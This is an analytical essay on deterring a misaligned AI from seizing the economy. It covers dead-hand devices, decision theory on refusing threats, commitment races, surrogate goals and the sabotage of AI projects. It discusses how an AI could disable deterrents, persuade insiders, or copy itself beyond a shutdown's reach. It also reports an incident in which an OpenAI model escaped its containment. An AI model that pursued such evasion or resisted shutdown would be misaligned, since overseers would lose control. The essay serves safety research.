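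Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for many AI accidents, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge or shut down a nuclear reactor. People can reset these quickly, so a false alarm does little harm. For an emergency shutdown of infrastructure across whole countries, he generally prefers a decision at the highest political level, after very reliable confirmation, because a false positive would be so destructive. He allows an exception for automatic shutdown where people have already lost much of their ability to respond, but only with extreme thresholds. A dead hand would fall under this exception. An extreme threshold would deter an AI only from the last few steps of a gradual takeover.

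### Keeping it out of the AI's reach

An AI that cannot deceive the sensors may try to disable the device itself. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how frontier AI systems have found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. People were using those discoveries to improve security, but a misaligned AI with the same skill could exploit such flaws, so a deterrent that depended on ordinary networked software would be poorly protected.

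Gruetzemacher argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent opponent if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence cannot overcome. For example, he wants every large power source to have a physical shutdown mechanism that people control and a cyberattack alone could not bypass, and he wants two people to have to authorise a restart. He draws on earlier RAND work on security engineering, which aims to close the reliable ways of attacking a system and leave the AI only uncertain ones, such as persuading the people in charge.

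Those people are then the weak point. Suppose 200 people have access to the device during its lifetime, and the AI has a 5% chance of persuading any one of them to help disable it. If a single insider can disable the device, the AI is almost certain to find one. If the insiders work in fixed pairs and both must cooperate, the AI has a 0.25% chance with a given pair and about a 22% chance with at least one of the 100 pairs, which leaves a credibility of 78%. This assumes that persuading one person doesn't help to persuade the other, which is optimistic. The AI might not need to lie, since it could truthfully tell the insiders that their machine might kill millions of people by mistake.

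An AI powerful enough to threaten all of humanity might still be deterred, because it would have to be confident of defeating the deterrent before it tried, and wrecking something is often easier than preventing someone else from wrecking it. One participant in *Mutual assured destruction used against AGI* argues instead that any such AI would also be powerful enough to defeat the deterrent. The original poster asks about building ten different mechanisms. If the AI had an independent 60% chance of defeating each one, its chance of defeating all ten would be 0.6%. At 90% each, it would be 35%, which would reduce the deterrent's credibility to 65%, just below two thirds.

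Adding more mechanisms raises the risk of an accident. If ten devices each have a 0.1% yearly chance of misfiring, the chance that at least one will misfire in a given year is about 1%. Designers would also have to decide what each device should do if it broke or someone interfered with it. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers that disconnect by default when they are compromised. A deterrent that followed the same principle would be hard to disable because tampering would trigger it, but water damage or a technician's mistake might trigger it too. A device that did nothing when damaged would avoid this danger, but it would give the AI a reason to damage it.

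Losing custody of the device completely could be worse than having no device, because an AI that gained control of the trigger could use it to threaten the device's builders. If the AI's payoff were 40 from trade and 35 from ruins, setting off the device would lower its payoff by only 5, while people's would fall from 60 to 5. The AI's threat would therefore be far more believable than theirs.

### How many false triggers people could accept

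Even a well-guarded device with good sensors would sometimes make mistakes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it cuts the yearly chance of an AI seizing the economy from 2% to 0.5%, and that an AI that succeeded would keep people poor.

Without the device, a seizure takes people from 60 to 20, a loss of 40. At a 2% chance, that is an average loss of 0.8 a year. With the device, a seizure or a false trigger leaves them in the ruins, a loss of 55. If *f* is the yearly chance of a false trigger, the device is worth having when

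55(0.5% + *f*) < 0.8,

which means that *f* must be below about 0.95%. The limit changes a great deal with the fate that people expect.

| Fate after a seizure without the device | Average yearly loss without the device | Highest acceptable yearly chance of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Death (0) | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| Poverty (20) | 0.8 | 0.95% |
| Comfort (45) | 0.3 | 0.045% |

A limit of 0.95% a year allows roughly one false trigger a century, and 0.045% allows one in about 2,200 years. At the higher rate, about two out of three activations would be mistakes, because false triggers would be nearly twice as common as seizures. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov could decide that the satellite warning he received was wrong, but a fully automatic device has no person who could make that decision.

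The limit is loosest when people expect to die, but then they would be willing to wreck the economy themselves and would need a machine only if they might not live long enough to do it. People who expect a comfortable life most need a machine to make the threat believable, but they can tolerate almost no errors. For them, the device must also deter very well. If it cut the chance of seizure only to 0.6%, they would be better off without it even if it never misfired, because they would suffer ruin instead of a comfortable life whenever it failed to deter.

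A greater danger of seizure would justify more risk. If the yearly chance were 10%, close to the figure Paul Christiano leaned towards for a takeover, and the device cut it to 2.5%, all the limits would be five times as high. Making the ruins more liveable would also justify more risk. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and backup power so that leaders will dare to order a shutdown when needed, and he expects this to help deter AI systems considering a takeover. If such preparations raised the value of the ruins to people from 5 to 15, the limit would rise from 0.95% to about 1.3% in the poverty case, and from 0.045% to about 0.17% in the comfort case.

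The builders would still have to show that the device met the limit. If they ran it unarmed and waited for mistakes, they would need about 315 years without one to be 95% confident that the yearly rate was below 0.95%, and about 6,600 years for 0.045%. They could instead run a thousand unarmed copies for seven years, but all the copies would be monitoring the same economy over the same period, and none would have been tested in an economy run mostly by AI.

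## Whether an AI would refuse to yield to threats

Even if an automatic deterrent works perfectly and the AI knows it, the AI might still seize the economy because it has a policy of ignoring threats. Doing so would leave it with 10 instead of the 40 it could have had from trade. But people who expect the AI to ignore their threat have less reason to make it, and without the threat the AI gets 100.

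### The case for refusing

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the argument with a blackmailer. She has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself, and it stops only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. The victim then learns by letter that it is running.

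Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best effects from now on. Suppose a blackmailer has started a program that will cost her victim $1,000,000 unless the victim pays her $1,000. A victim who follows the theory pays, because the program is already running and paying loses less money. The blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. An AI that reasons the same way will make a deal when it faces a working device.

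Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is computed, including in a blackmailer's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the victim and the prediction to two calculators doing the same sum, which must agree if both are working. When the victim imagines refusing, he therefore also imagines that the blackmailer predicted his refusal and left him alone, so he refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. Updateless decision theory also recommends refusing, but for a different reason. The agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned what situation it was in, much as someone might pay up on a lost bet because the bet was a good one to accept.

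Applied to an AI and a threat to wreck the economy, the argument has four premises:

1. People make the threat only if they expect it to work.
2. They can predict well enough whether the AI would yield.
3. The AI would rather never face the threat than yield to it.
4. The AI can adopt a policy of refusing and keep to it after people have made the threat.

If all four conditions hold, the AI should refuse. The third holds here, since the AI gets 100 without the threat and 40 by yielding. The fourth does not require an unusual decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents that follow causal decision theory would give something up for the chance to bind themselves to refuse, so an AI that could rewrite itself might do so before anyone threatened it.

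Writers disagree about whether refusing is rational once the threat exists, as they did about Kavka's and Gauthier's retaliators. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, imagines a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once, and who knows he will never be in such a position again. Schwarz thinks he would be insane not to pay. People who refuse are blackmailed less often, but this victim is already being blackmailed and can't change that. Schwarz also objects that functional decision theory asks agents to suppose that a mathematical function gives an answer it does not give, and nobody has a good account of how to assign probabilities under such a supposition. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that functional decision theory is not really a rival to causal decision theory and would be better called commitment theory.

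For people who want to deter an AI, whether it would refuse to yield matters more than whether refusing is rational. Schwarz notes that a victim who uses only ordinary causal reasoning also discourages blackmail if he would rather ruin his blackmailer than submit. A proud or vengeful AI could therefore ignore threats without having any view about decision theory. Current models provide little evidence either way. They seldom backed down in Payne's war games, but the rules rewarded escalation.

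### Whether people would respond to the policy

Refusing to yield can help an AI only by discouraging people from building the device, so it does nothing against a device they would have built anyway. In the blackmail case, the possible loss is a thousand times the payment, so if the blackmailer sometimes wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay, refusing is worthwhile only while such errors happen less than 0.1% of the time.

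The economic game is much kinder to refusal, because yielding costs the AI 60 and ruin costs it 90. Suppose the device is certain to work. Let *a* be the chance that people build it if the AI's policy is to refuse, and *b* the chance if its policy is to yield. An AI that refuses always seizes, and expects

100 − 90*a*.

An AI that yields trades if there is a device and seizes if there isn't, so it expects

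100 − 60*b*.

Refusing is better when *a* is less than two thirds of *b*, which means the policy has to cut the chance that people build the device by more than a third. If it cuts the chance from 90% to 30%, the AI gets 73 by refusing and 46 by yielding. If it cuts the chance only to 80%, the AI gets 28 by refusing and still gets 46 by yielding.

How much an AI's policy of refusing to yield matters to people depends on what they expect to happen to them. People who expect poverty will build the device even if it has only a modest chance of deterring the AI, while people who expect comfort will build it only if that chance is high. Those who expect to die should build it whatever the AI's policy is. An AI can therefore most easily discourage the people it would treat well from building the device.

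People also have to know about the AI's policy for it to deter them. A government may have finished its device before the AI existed, or built it to please voters, without considering whether the AI would yield. The comments on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discuss a similar case. A driver with a policy of ignoring threats should still swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, but the policy rules out swerving if somebody rolled the boulder because drivers swerve, since swerving would lead people to roll more. One commenter objects that this gives people a reason to disguise their threats as natural events.

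The fact that people built a dead hand doesn't determine how an AI should respond to it. The AI has to judge whether the builders considered how it would react, and whether they would have stopped if they had expected it to refuse. If they never considered its reaction, the AI should treat the device like a natural hazard, such as a falling boulder, and trade.

People's poor understanding of AI could even help their threats work. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor has the advantage, because it can commit itself and the better predictor will see that it has. An AI might know that people had built the device, while people could not see the AI's policy of refusing to yield, which was meant to discourage them. When both sides can predict each other perfectly, the essay finds no obvious answer. The threatener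 may give up because it foresees that the target would refuse, or the target may yield because it foresees that the threatener would follow through.

### Extortion or self-defence

A policy of refusing threats needs a definition of a threat, because an AI that ignored every penalty would also ignore ordinary ones, such as a landlord's penalty for unpaid rent. *Factors of extortion scenarios* starts with a simple case. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

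The essay distinguishes trade, extortion and retaliation by comparing each with a default, which might be what each side would have done if it were just pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both sides better off than the default. Extortion is a threat to make someone worse off than the default unless they hand something over, and carrying it out usually hurts the extortionist too. Retaliation also harms both sides, but it is a response to something harmful or uncooperative the other side did.

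These definitions fit poorly with laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. An egoist would walk past by default, so such a law technically extorts help from him. But most people are better off with the law and consider it legitimate.

One LessWrong commenter proposes a different test, using the example of a lender who will repossess your house if you don't pay the mortgage. If carrying out the warning leaves the lender no worse off than never having given it, the warning is not a threat in the relevant sense, and a sensible person takes it into account. The test is awkward to apply to crime, because a state may lose money by jailing a particular thief and do it only to deter others. The post's defender therefore thinks that punishment that exists only to deter would not work on smarter agents. Another commenter replies that the state has good reason to make an example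 of thieves, so a smart thief should believe it will.

A vow to wreck the economy after a seizure fits two of the essay's definitions. It is retaliation because it responds to a robbery. But people who expected to survive a seizure would by default leave the economy alone, so they are also threatening to hurt themselves and the AI to get something, as Alice does. If the AI pursues its own interests, its default is to take everything.

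By the mortgage test, even an AI that ignores threats should take a vow to wreck the economy seriously if it comes from people who expect the AI to kill them. They would rather have the ruins, so wrecking the economy is like repossessing a house for them. People who expect poverty or comfort would lose 15 or 40 by wrecking the economy, so their vow counts as a threat and the AI ignores it, even though they are the ones who needed a commitment device.

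An AI may also deny that people own the economy, in which case it will not see seizing the economy as robbery. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests a standard that doesn't depend on ownership, which is to judge a practice by whether the average agent is better off in a world that has it. Penalties for robbery meet this standard if anyone might be robbed. An AI that expected to meet stronger AIs would have some reason to support such penalties, but one that was sure of remaining the strongest would not.

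### Commitment races

If refusing works by influencing what people do, each side wants to commit to its policy before the other does. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the driver who throws out the steering wheel first wins. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and yield to anyone who has credibly threatened them.

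An agent commits first if it binds itself before learning what the other has done, even if the other committed earlier in time. An agent that waits to learn more may find that its opponent has already committed, and then its best response is to give way. This tempts agents to commit early, while they still know little.

The danger is that both sides commit themselves before learning about the other. If people build the device and the AI learns of it before settling its own policy, the AI trades, and the payoffs are 40 for the AI and 60 for people. If the AI first makes clear that it will seize regardless, people who expect poverty don't build the device, and the AI gets 100 and people get 20. If both sides commit before learning about the other, the AI seizes, the device goes off, and the AI gets 10 and people get 5. If each side independently has a 50% chance of committing before it learns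 about the other, this last outcome happens a quarter of the time.

Refusing to yield to threats can lead to conflict even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. They use slightly different formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable request as bullying, and when they meet years later they are already committed to all-out war. People and an AI could easily disagree more than these two AIs do when deciding how to divide an economy.

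One objection is that such conflicts are rare among humans. Kokotajlo replies that humans find it hard to commit themselves for life, while an AI might only have to change its own code. An AI might also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately couldn't bind herself to do it.

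### Whether more capable agents would avoid the race

Some people think superintelligent agents would solve this easily. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that nobody has to hurry to commit, because an agent can avoid looking at its opponent's commitment until it has chosen its own. Both agents can then think carefully and make compatible demands. If the demands overlap a little, the agents can punish each other a little. In the post's example, two agents each demand 51% of a pie, each destroys some of the other's share, and both end up with 47%.

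Within days the post's author added a warning about a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that refuses to yield to threats might do better by making an exception for opponents who committed themselves without knowing that it would. Yielding to them would not encourage such commitments, since they didn't know about the exception. But if careful agents make that exception, committing in ignorance benefits those who do it, and the race to commit may start again.

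Updateless agents do not clearly escape this problem either. Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents have a reason to do it as early as possible. An updateless AI that initially expected people to back down might resolve to seize the economy and keep to that plan even after learning that they had built a doomsday device. If the discovery changed its mind, people could control it by building such a device. The more an agent lets what it learns about its opponent affect its choices, the easier it is to coerce, but limiting that influence makes conflict with an equally stubborn opponent more likely.

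A commenter on the LessWrong post makes a related objection to the claim that such agents would never face threats. The threatener is in the same position as the target, because each wants a policy, of threatening or of refusing, that makes the other's policy pointless. Cooperation among many potential victims, or something else, may favour the target, but the theory alone does not determine who wins. Greater intelligence need not settle it either, because it helps both sides seek an advantage as well as an agreement.

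*A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in 2026, tries to describe these contests without assuming that they end well. Each of two AIs chooses a program to bargain for it, and that program can respond to the other side's program. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise demand half and fight if refused. Before the AIs know which programs they face, each can make partial commitments, think longer, develop new abilities, or open and close channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments.

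An AI might close a channel to show its opponent that an early demand cannot influence it. This is risky because the opponent may do the same. In the model, the AIs do not necessarily predict each other well or settle on a Nash equilibrium, so even sophisticated agents could make incompatible demands.

People could close a channel too. A government could announce that it would finish its device without studying the AI's attitude to threats, so that refusal could not stop construction. If the AI believed this, *a* would equal *b* in the earlier calculation, and the AI would do better to yield. But if the AI had already bound itself to refuse, the finished device would be certain to go off.

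In the bargaining model, commitments are fully credible and neither side has private information, so it is a poor fit for people facing an AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, warns in its 2026 research agenda that even credible commitments can go wrong. Two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something before either can check what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but an AI that makes this promise gives its opponent a reason to demand more.

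### Yielding only sometimes

An AI can discourage threats without always refusing them. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* starts with an ultimatum game in which two players have $10 to split and an equal split is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 they would get from a fair offer, and the responder still gets the $4 most of the time.

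The same rule works for threats to the economy. Suppose that 60 is a fair payoff for people, but they threaten to wreck the economy unless the AI accepts terms that would give them 75. If the AI yields with probability *y* and people wreck the economy when it refuses, they average

75*y* + 5(1 − *y*) = 5 + 70*y*.

This is less than 60 if *y* is just under 55/70, about 78%. People who know the AI's policy do better by asking for 60, so they never make the larger demand.

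If they make it anyway, because they misjudge the AI or don't believe it will refuse, they ruin the economy about a fifth of the time. If the terms would leave the AI 25, it would average about 22 by following the rule, compared with 25 by always yielding and 10 by always refusing. The AI therefore loses much less by following the rule than by always refusing, but a one-in-five chance of ruin is still terrible for both sides.

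It also requires the two sides to agree about what is fair. An AI that accepted 60 as people's fair share would always yield to a threat that demanded only 60, so the original deterrent would work. The next table shows what happens if the AI thinks people deserve less.

| Payoff the AI considers fair for people | Chance that it yields to a demand for 60 | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 0% |
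| 45 | Just under 73% | 27% |
| 20 | Just under 27% | 73% |

An AI that thought people deserved only poverty would behave almost like one that refused all threats. Under the rule, people should stop asking for 60, but those who thought 60 was fair might reasonably refuse.

The AI also has to know how bad ruin would be for people, since the formula depends on it. The post advises an agent that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs to refuse outright. The AI must also stick to its first answer. If people could demand 75 and then fall back to 60 whenever it refused, they would average about 72 and always start high. The AI could prevent this by rejecting any second offer, but then it would also reject offers people had improved for honest reasons, such as discovering they had overestimated their position. One commenter suspects that with many more options than a simple split, the rule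 could work out almost as badly as never giving in. No one in the discussion has derived the rule from a formal version of the decision theory behind it.

### Making a failed threat less destructive

Another approach is to reduce the damage when threats fail. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses, Bob's business is unharmed.

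An AI that wanted an economy could similarly come to care about a set of worthless digital tokens as much as about the economy. People would then threaten to delete the tokens, and if the threat failed they would do so and leave the power stations running. The AI would have lost nothing by its original goals, and people who expected poverty would have 20 instead of 5. But people who expected to die would have 0 instead of 5, so they should keep threatening the power stations.

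Oesterheld and colleagues also want carrying out the new threat to be as bad for the threatener as carrying out the old one. Deleting tokens would hardly hurt people, so they could threaten it much more freely, and the AI would have good reason not to adopt the goal. It would be hard to find a substitute that hurt people enough to leave the bargaining unchanged but was still much better for them than wrecking their economy.

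The greater difficulty is that the threatener must believe the agent really has the surrogate goal, and a misaligned AI would have a strong motive to fake it. If people aimed their device at tokens that the AI secretly didn't care about, it could seize the economy and keep the full 100. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* considers a threatener who wrongly suspects a ruse and so threatens the original goal. The result is no worse than if there had been no surrogate. Cautious people would likewise leave the device aimed at the power stations.

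Developers can at least get a cooperative language model to respond to a surrogate threat, such as a threat to burn money, as it would to an ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this with 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal of preventing the burning worked poorly. Splitting the task into three prompts worked much better. The first detected a surrogate threat, the second rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and the third asked for a response without revealing the change. Further training on examples (fine-tuning) worked about as well as the three prompts but had more side effects, though they tried it only on the old GPT-3.5. These methods don't give a threatener a way to check the goals of an AI that is trying to deceive him.

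Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another kind with an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One insists on half the influence over those values, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep those demands but agree in advance that if bargaining fails, they will both try to take over without using the device. That may still be a disaster, but it is better for both than setting off the device.

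An agent may demand more, though, once failure is less frightening. The Center therefore looks for arrangements in which each side demands only what it would have if the other had not agreed to the safer fallback. In the illustrative game, if people and the AI replaced ruin with something less bad for the AI, and the AI took this into account, the disaster would be milder but more likely. The threat would have to be more credible to deter the AI, just as it would if the AI could salvage more from the ruins.

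Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by adjusting all the outcomes together. In their version of Chicken, two players who both drive on get −9 each. If only one drives on, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The players agree to play with tokens instead, and to convert each token result into real actions and payments that are at least as good for both of them. A crash then gives them −2 each, a lone driver gets 5 while the player who swerves gets 3, and two swerves give 4 each. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons as before for choosing one move over another. They should therefore play as they would have in the original game, and neither can end up worse off.

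Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several versions of this method on randomly generated games. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements much more common. Without payments, the method cannot help in the illustrative game. In both trade and an intact seizure, neither side can gain unless the other loses, so the payoffs for those two outcomes must stay the same. A rescaling that keeps two different payoffs the same also keeps all the others the same, including those for ruin. Payments could make an improvement possible, but some of them would have to come from an AI that had already taken control of the economy, and people would have only its promise to pay.

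## Less destructive ways to raise the price of seizure

People can also make their threat milder without any help from the AI. They could threaten only part of the economy, or threaten to switch off only the AI. Carrying out such a threat would harm them less, so the AI has less reason to doubt it, though it may also have less to fear.

### Damage in instalments

*Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell 1989) models states that inflict small amounts of damage on each other to make the threat of further damage believable. Each blow is deliberate and limited, unlike in brinkmanship, where the sides raise a shared risk of total disaster. The model suggests that states prefer the less destructive blows. Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* gives one reason for restraint. After a limited blow, the victim still has something to lose and may hold back for fear of losing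 it, but an unlimited attack removes that fear.

Suppose an AI has seized the economy and means to keep people poor, and people can wreck the economy a tenth at a time. The first blow lowers their payoff from 20 to 18.5. If it persuades the AI to return to trade, they get 54.5, slightly less than the usual 60 because of the damage. With a probability *g* that the AI gives way, the blow is worth striking if

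54.5*g* + 18.5(1 − *g*) > 20,

which means that *g* is above about 4%. For people who expect comfort, *g* has to exceed 30%. Wrecking everything at once could never pay in this way, because the AI would have nothing left to save by giving in.

After the first blow, the seized economy is worth 91 to the AI and trade in the damaged economy is worth 37, so the AI gives way only if it expects at least seven more blows. But people have no reason to strike the last blow, since they would have nothing left to threaten afterwards. The AI can reason backwards from there, as in Selten's chain-store paradox, and conclude that no more blows will follow the first. Limited retaliation therefore works only when the AI is unsure how determined people are, and Powell's model assumes this uncertainty.

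A blow signals resolve if irresolute people would probably not have struck it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 30% chance that people are stubborn enough to wreck everything. If irresolute people would strike the first blow too, the AI's estimate stays at 30%, and the blow only warns it that people have noticed the seizure and have a working weapon. If irresolute people would strike only 20% of the time, the estimate rises to 68%, just past the two-thirds threshold. Almost anybody might strike a blow that is worth striking for a 4% chance of success, so such a blow is weak evidence of resolve. To show resolve, a blow would have to hurt the people who struck it, for example by leaving the capital without power for a week in winter.

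A warning can still help if the AI didn't know that people had the means to hurt it. But it also gives the AI time to find and disable the means they have left. If each blow gave it a 20% chance of doing so, people would have only a 21% chance of being able to strike seven more times after the first.

### Switching off the AI

Switching off the AI's data centres would spare the power stations, ports and hospitals. Suppose people who did this after an attempted seizure would get 50, because they would keep the economy but lose the AI's work. They would prefer that to either poverty or comfort under the AI, so they would want to do it whichever of the two they expected, and they would not need a doomsday machine to convince the AI that they would. If a shutdown left the AI with nothing, it would trade as long as it thought a shutdown was more than 60% likely.

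The AI would then mostly doubt whether people could switch it off. People might also become less willing to do so as they came to rely on AI. If doing without it lowered their payoff from 50 to 40, they would rather live comfortably under the AI than switch it off.

OpenAI has shown that a developer will accept some loss to stop its own systems. On 20 September 2026 one of its research models, which was supposed to work offline, found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

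OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools, because the incident had disproved an assumption in its safety case (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). On 23 October, the company said it had resumed training, with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

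OpenAI has also built a central halt system, described in its *Control Room*, that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, and the next time the job asks to run the model, the computers check its permission and refuse. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until it works again. This is a small-scale dead hand, because it acts when its controller is gone. A false trigger wastes only some computing time, so OpenAI can make the system sensitive.

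This is far from deterring a hostile AI. The pause interrupted one company's research for a few weeks at most, and nobody lost heating or hospital care. The model seems to have been trying to get an answer to a question, not to gain control. OpenAI was also repairing a fault rather than carrying out a threat, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would behave towards an AI bargaining with it or offering its managers a comfortable life.

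OpenAI's record does give it some credibility on smaller matters. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes a similar step by its main rival. But a short pause by a company that plans to resume is little evidence of whether it would switch off its products for good. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping.

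Control Room also works only on computers that OpenAI controls. It covers the company's research, while separate arrangements cover public services. An AI preparing a seizure would try to place copies of itself elsewhere. If five different owners each had a copy, and each had an independent 90% chance of switching it off, the chance of all five succeeding would be 59%, which is just too low to deter the AI.

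### Keeping the AI dependent on people

People could instead keep AI dependent on them, so that an AI that killed everyone would also lose its data centres. Nobody would have to carry out a threat, and there would be no device to misfire.

To keep AI dependent on people, governments would delay giving it full control of power plants and supply chains, keep human workers essential to chipmaking, and require data centres to be designed so that they cannot run unless staff do some of the physical work.

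An AI could still seize the economy and keep its engineers at their posts. The engineers could go on strike, a form of limited retaliation that can start small, leaves the power stations intact and ends when the AI gives way. But an AI that controlled the supply of food and money might break the strike, or pay the few workers it needed most to keep working.

Dependence also means that people give up some of what automation would produce. Suppose this lowers the value of trade by a tenth, from 60 to 54 for people and from 40 to 36 for the AI, and that resentful workers are less productive, so the seized economy is worth 70 to the AI instead of 100. To deter seizure, the threat to wreck the economy then has to be more than 57% credible, down from 67%.

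The benefit lasts only while the AI needs the workers. Once it has robots that can replace them after a seizure, the seized economy is worth 100 to it again. If the restrictions on automation are still in force, they give the AI an extra reason to seize control, because trade is still worth only 36. The threshold then rises to 71%, higher than if people had never tried to keep the AI dependent.

The restrictions would be hard to keep in force even before that. A company that replaced the last workers in its data centres would have lower costs than one that obeyed the rule, and a government that held back automation would worry about rivals that did not. Requiring a person to press a button would help little, since a simple robot could press it. AI would have to depend on people for work that machines still do badly, such as repairing equipment in unfamiliar places, and that work shrinks as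 robots improve. Workers kept on only because of the rule may also lose the skills that made them necessary.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI

Governments can also threaten each other's AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds, with anything from a secret cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. According to the paper, the leading AI powers are already in this position. The argument also applies to accidents, because a state that lost control of its AI would endanger everyone.

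A government that damages a foreign data centre, rather than wrecking its own economy, keeps its power stations unless the other side hits back. It would also act before the rival's AI project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), though its name recalls mutual assured destruction, relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. It therefore avoids the question of why anyone would take revenge after they had already lost.

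MAIM, however, is aimed at governments, not AIs. It could keep a dangerous AI from being finished, but it gives an existing AI no reason to trade. It may not deter governments either. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, since both lose the programme. In terms of the two-thirds condition, the state gives up as much by complying as it loses if its rivals carry out the threat. The threat then has to be 100% credible, because any chance of escaping sabotage makes it worthwhile to continue.

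MIRI argues that sabotage would usually only delay an AI programme, because developers can go back to a copy of the model from before the attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to wreck uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In role-playing exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Delay is a small penalty for a government that hopes to dominate the world or fears that a rival will. A stronger threat would have to include attacks on other targets, which would increase the danger of war.

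MIRI also considers the plan circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which are both easier to observe. That would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Escalating sabotage would slow its project and make it spend money on protection. Reserving the worst attacks for the riskiest methods would also push it towards safer ones. They propose fully automated AI research as one clear red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that vague red lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently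 destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The power-grid example is weak, because a rival may not have wanted to attack the grid anyway. The point about slowing a determined rival is stronger, but it supports MAIM as a way to obstruct rivals and leaves Rehman's objection to it as a deterrent mostly unanswered. Rehman and colleagues also call the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against the real aggression, a bid for total dominance. This repeats the dispute over whether a vow to wreck the economy is extortion.

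The capacity for sabotage might also be useful against an AI. If an AI took over the American economy, a foreign government could strike the AI's data centres without blacking out its own cities, so its threat would be more believable than an American one. But the AI could offer that government a share of the economy in return for not attacking, and a mistaken strike could start a war between countries that were both still under human control.

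Rehman's objection suggests two remedies: making sabotage worse than stopping, or making stopping more attractive. MIRI sees promise in the second and recommends studying threats combined with inducements, including believable assurances that rivals would share the benefits of AI.

### Making it safe to comply

Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" can deter someone only if he believes he will not be shot if he stops. Present law gives a misaligned AI no such assurance.

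Let *h* be the AI's estimate of the probability that people will honour the trade, and suppose it gets nothing if they don't. Trade is worth 40*h* to it, so the threat to wreck the economy has to have a credibility above

(100 − 40*h*)/90.

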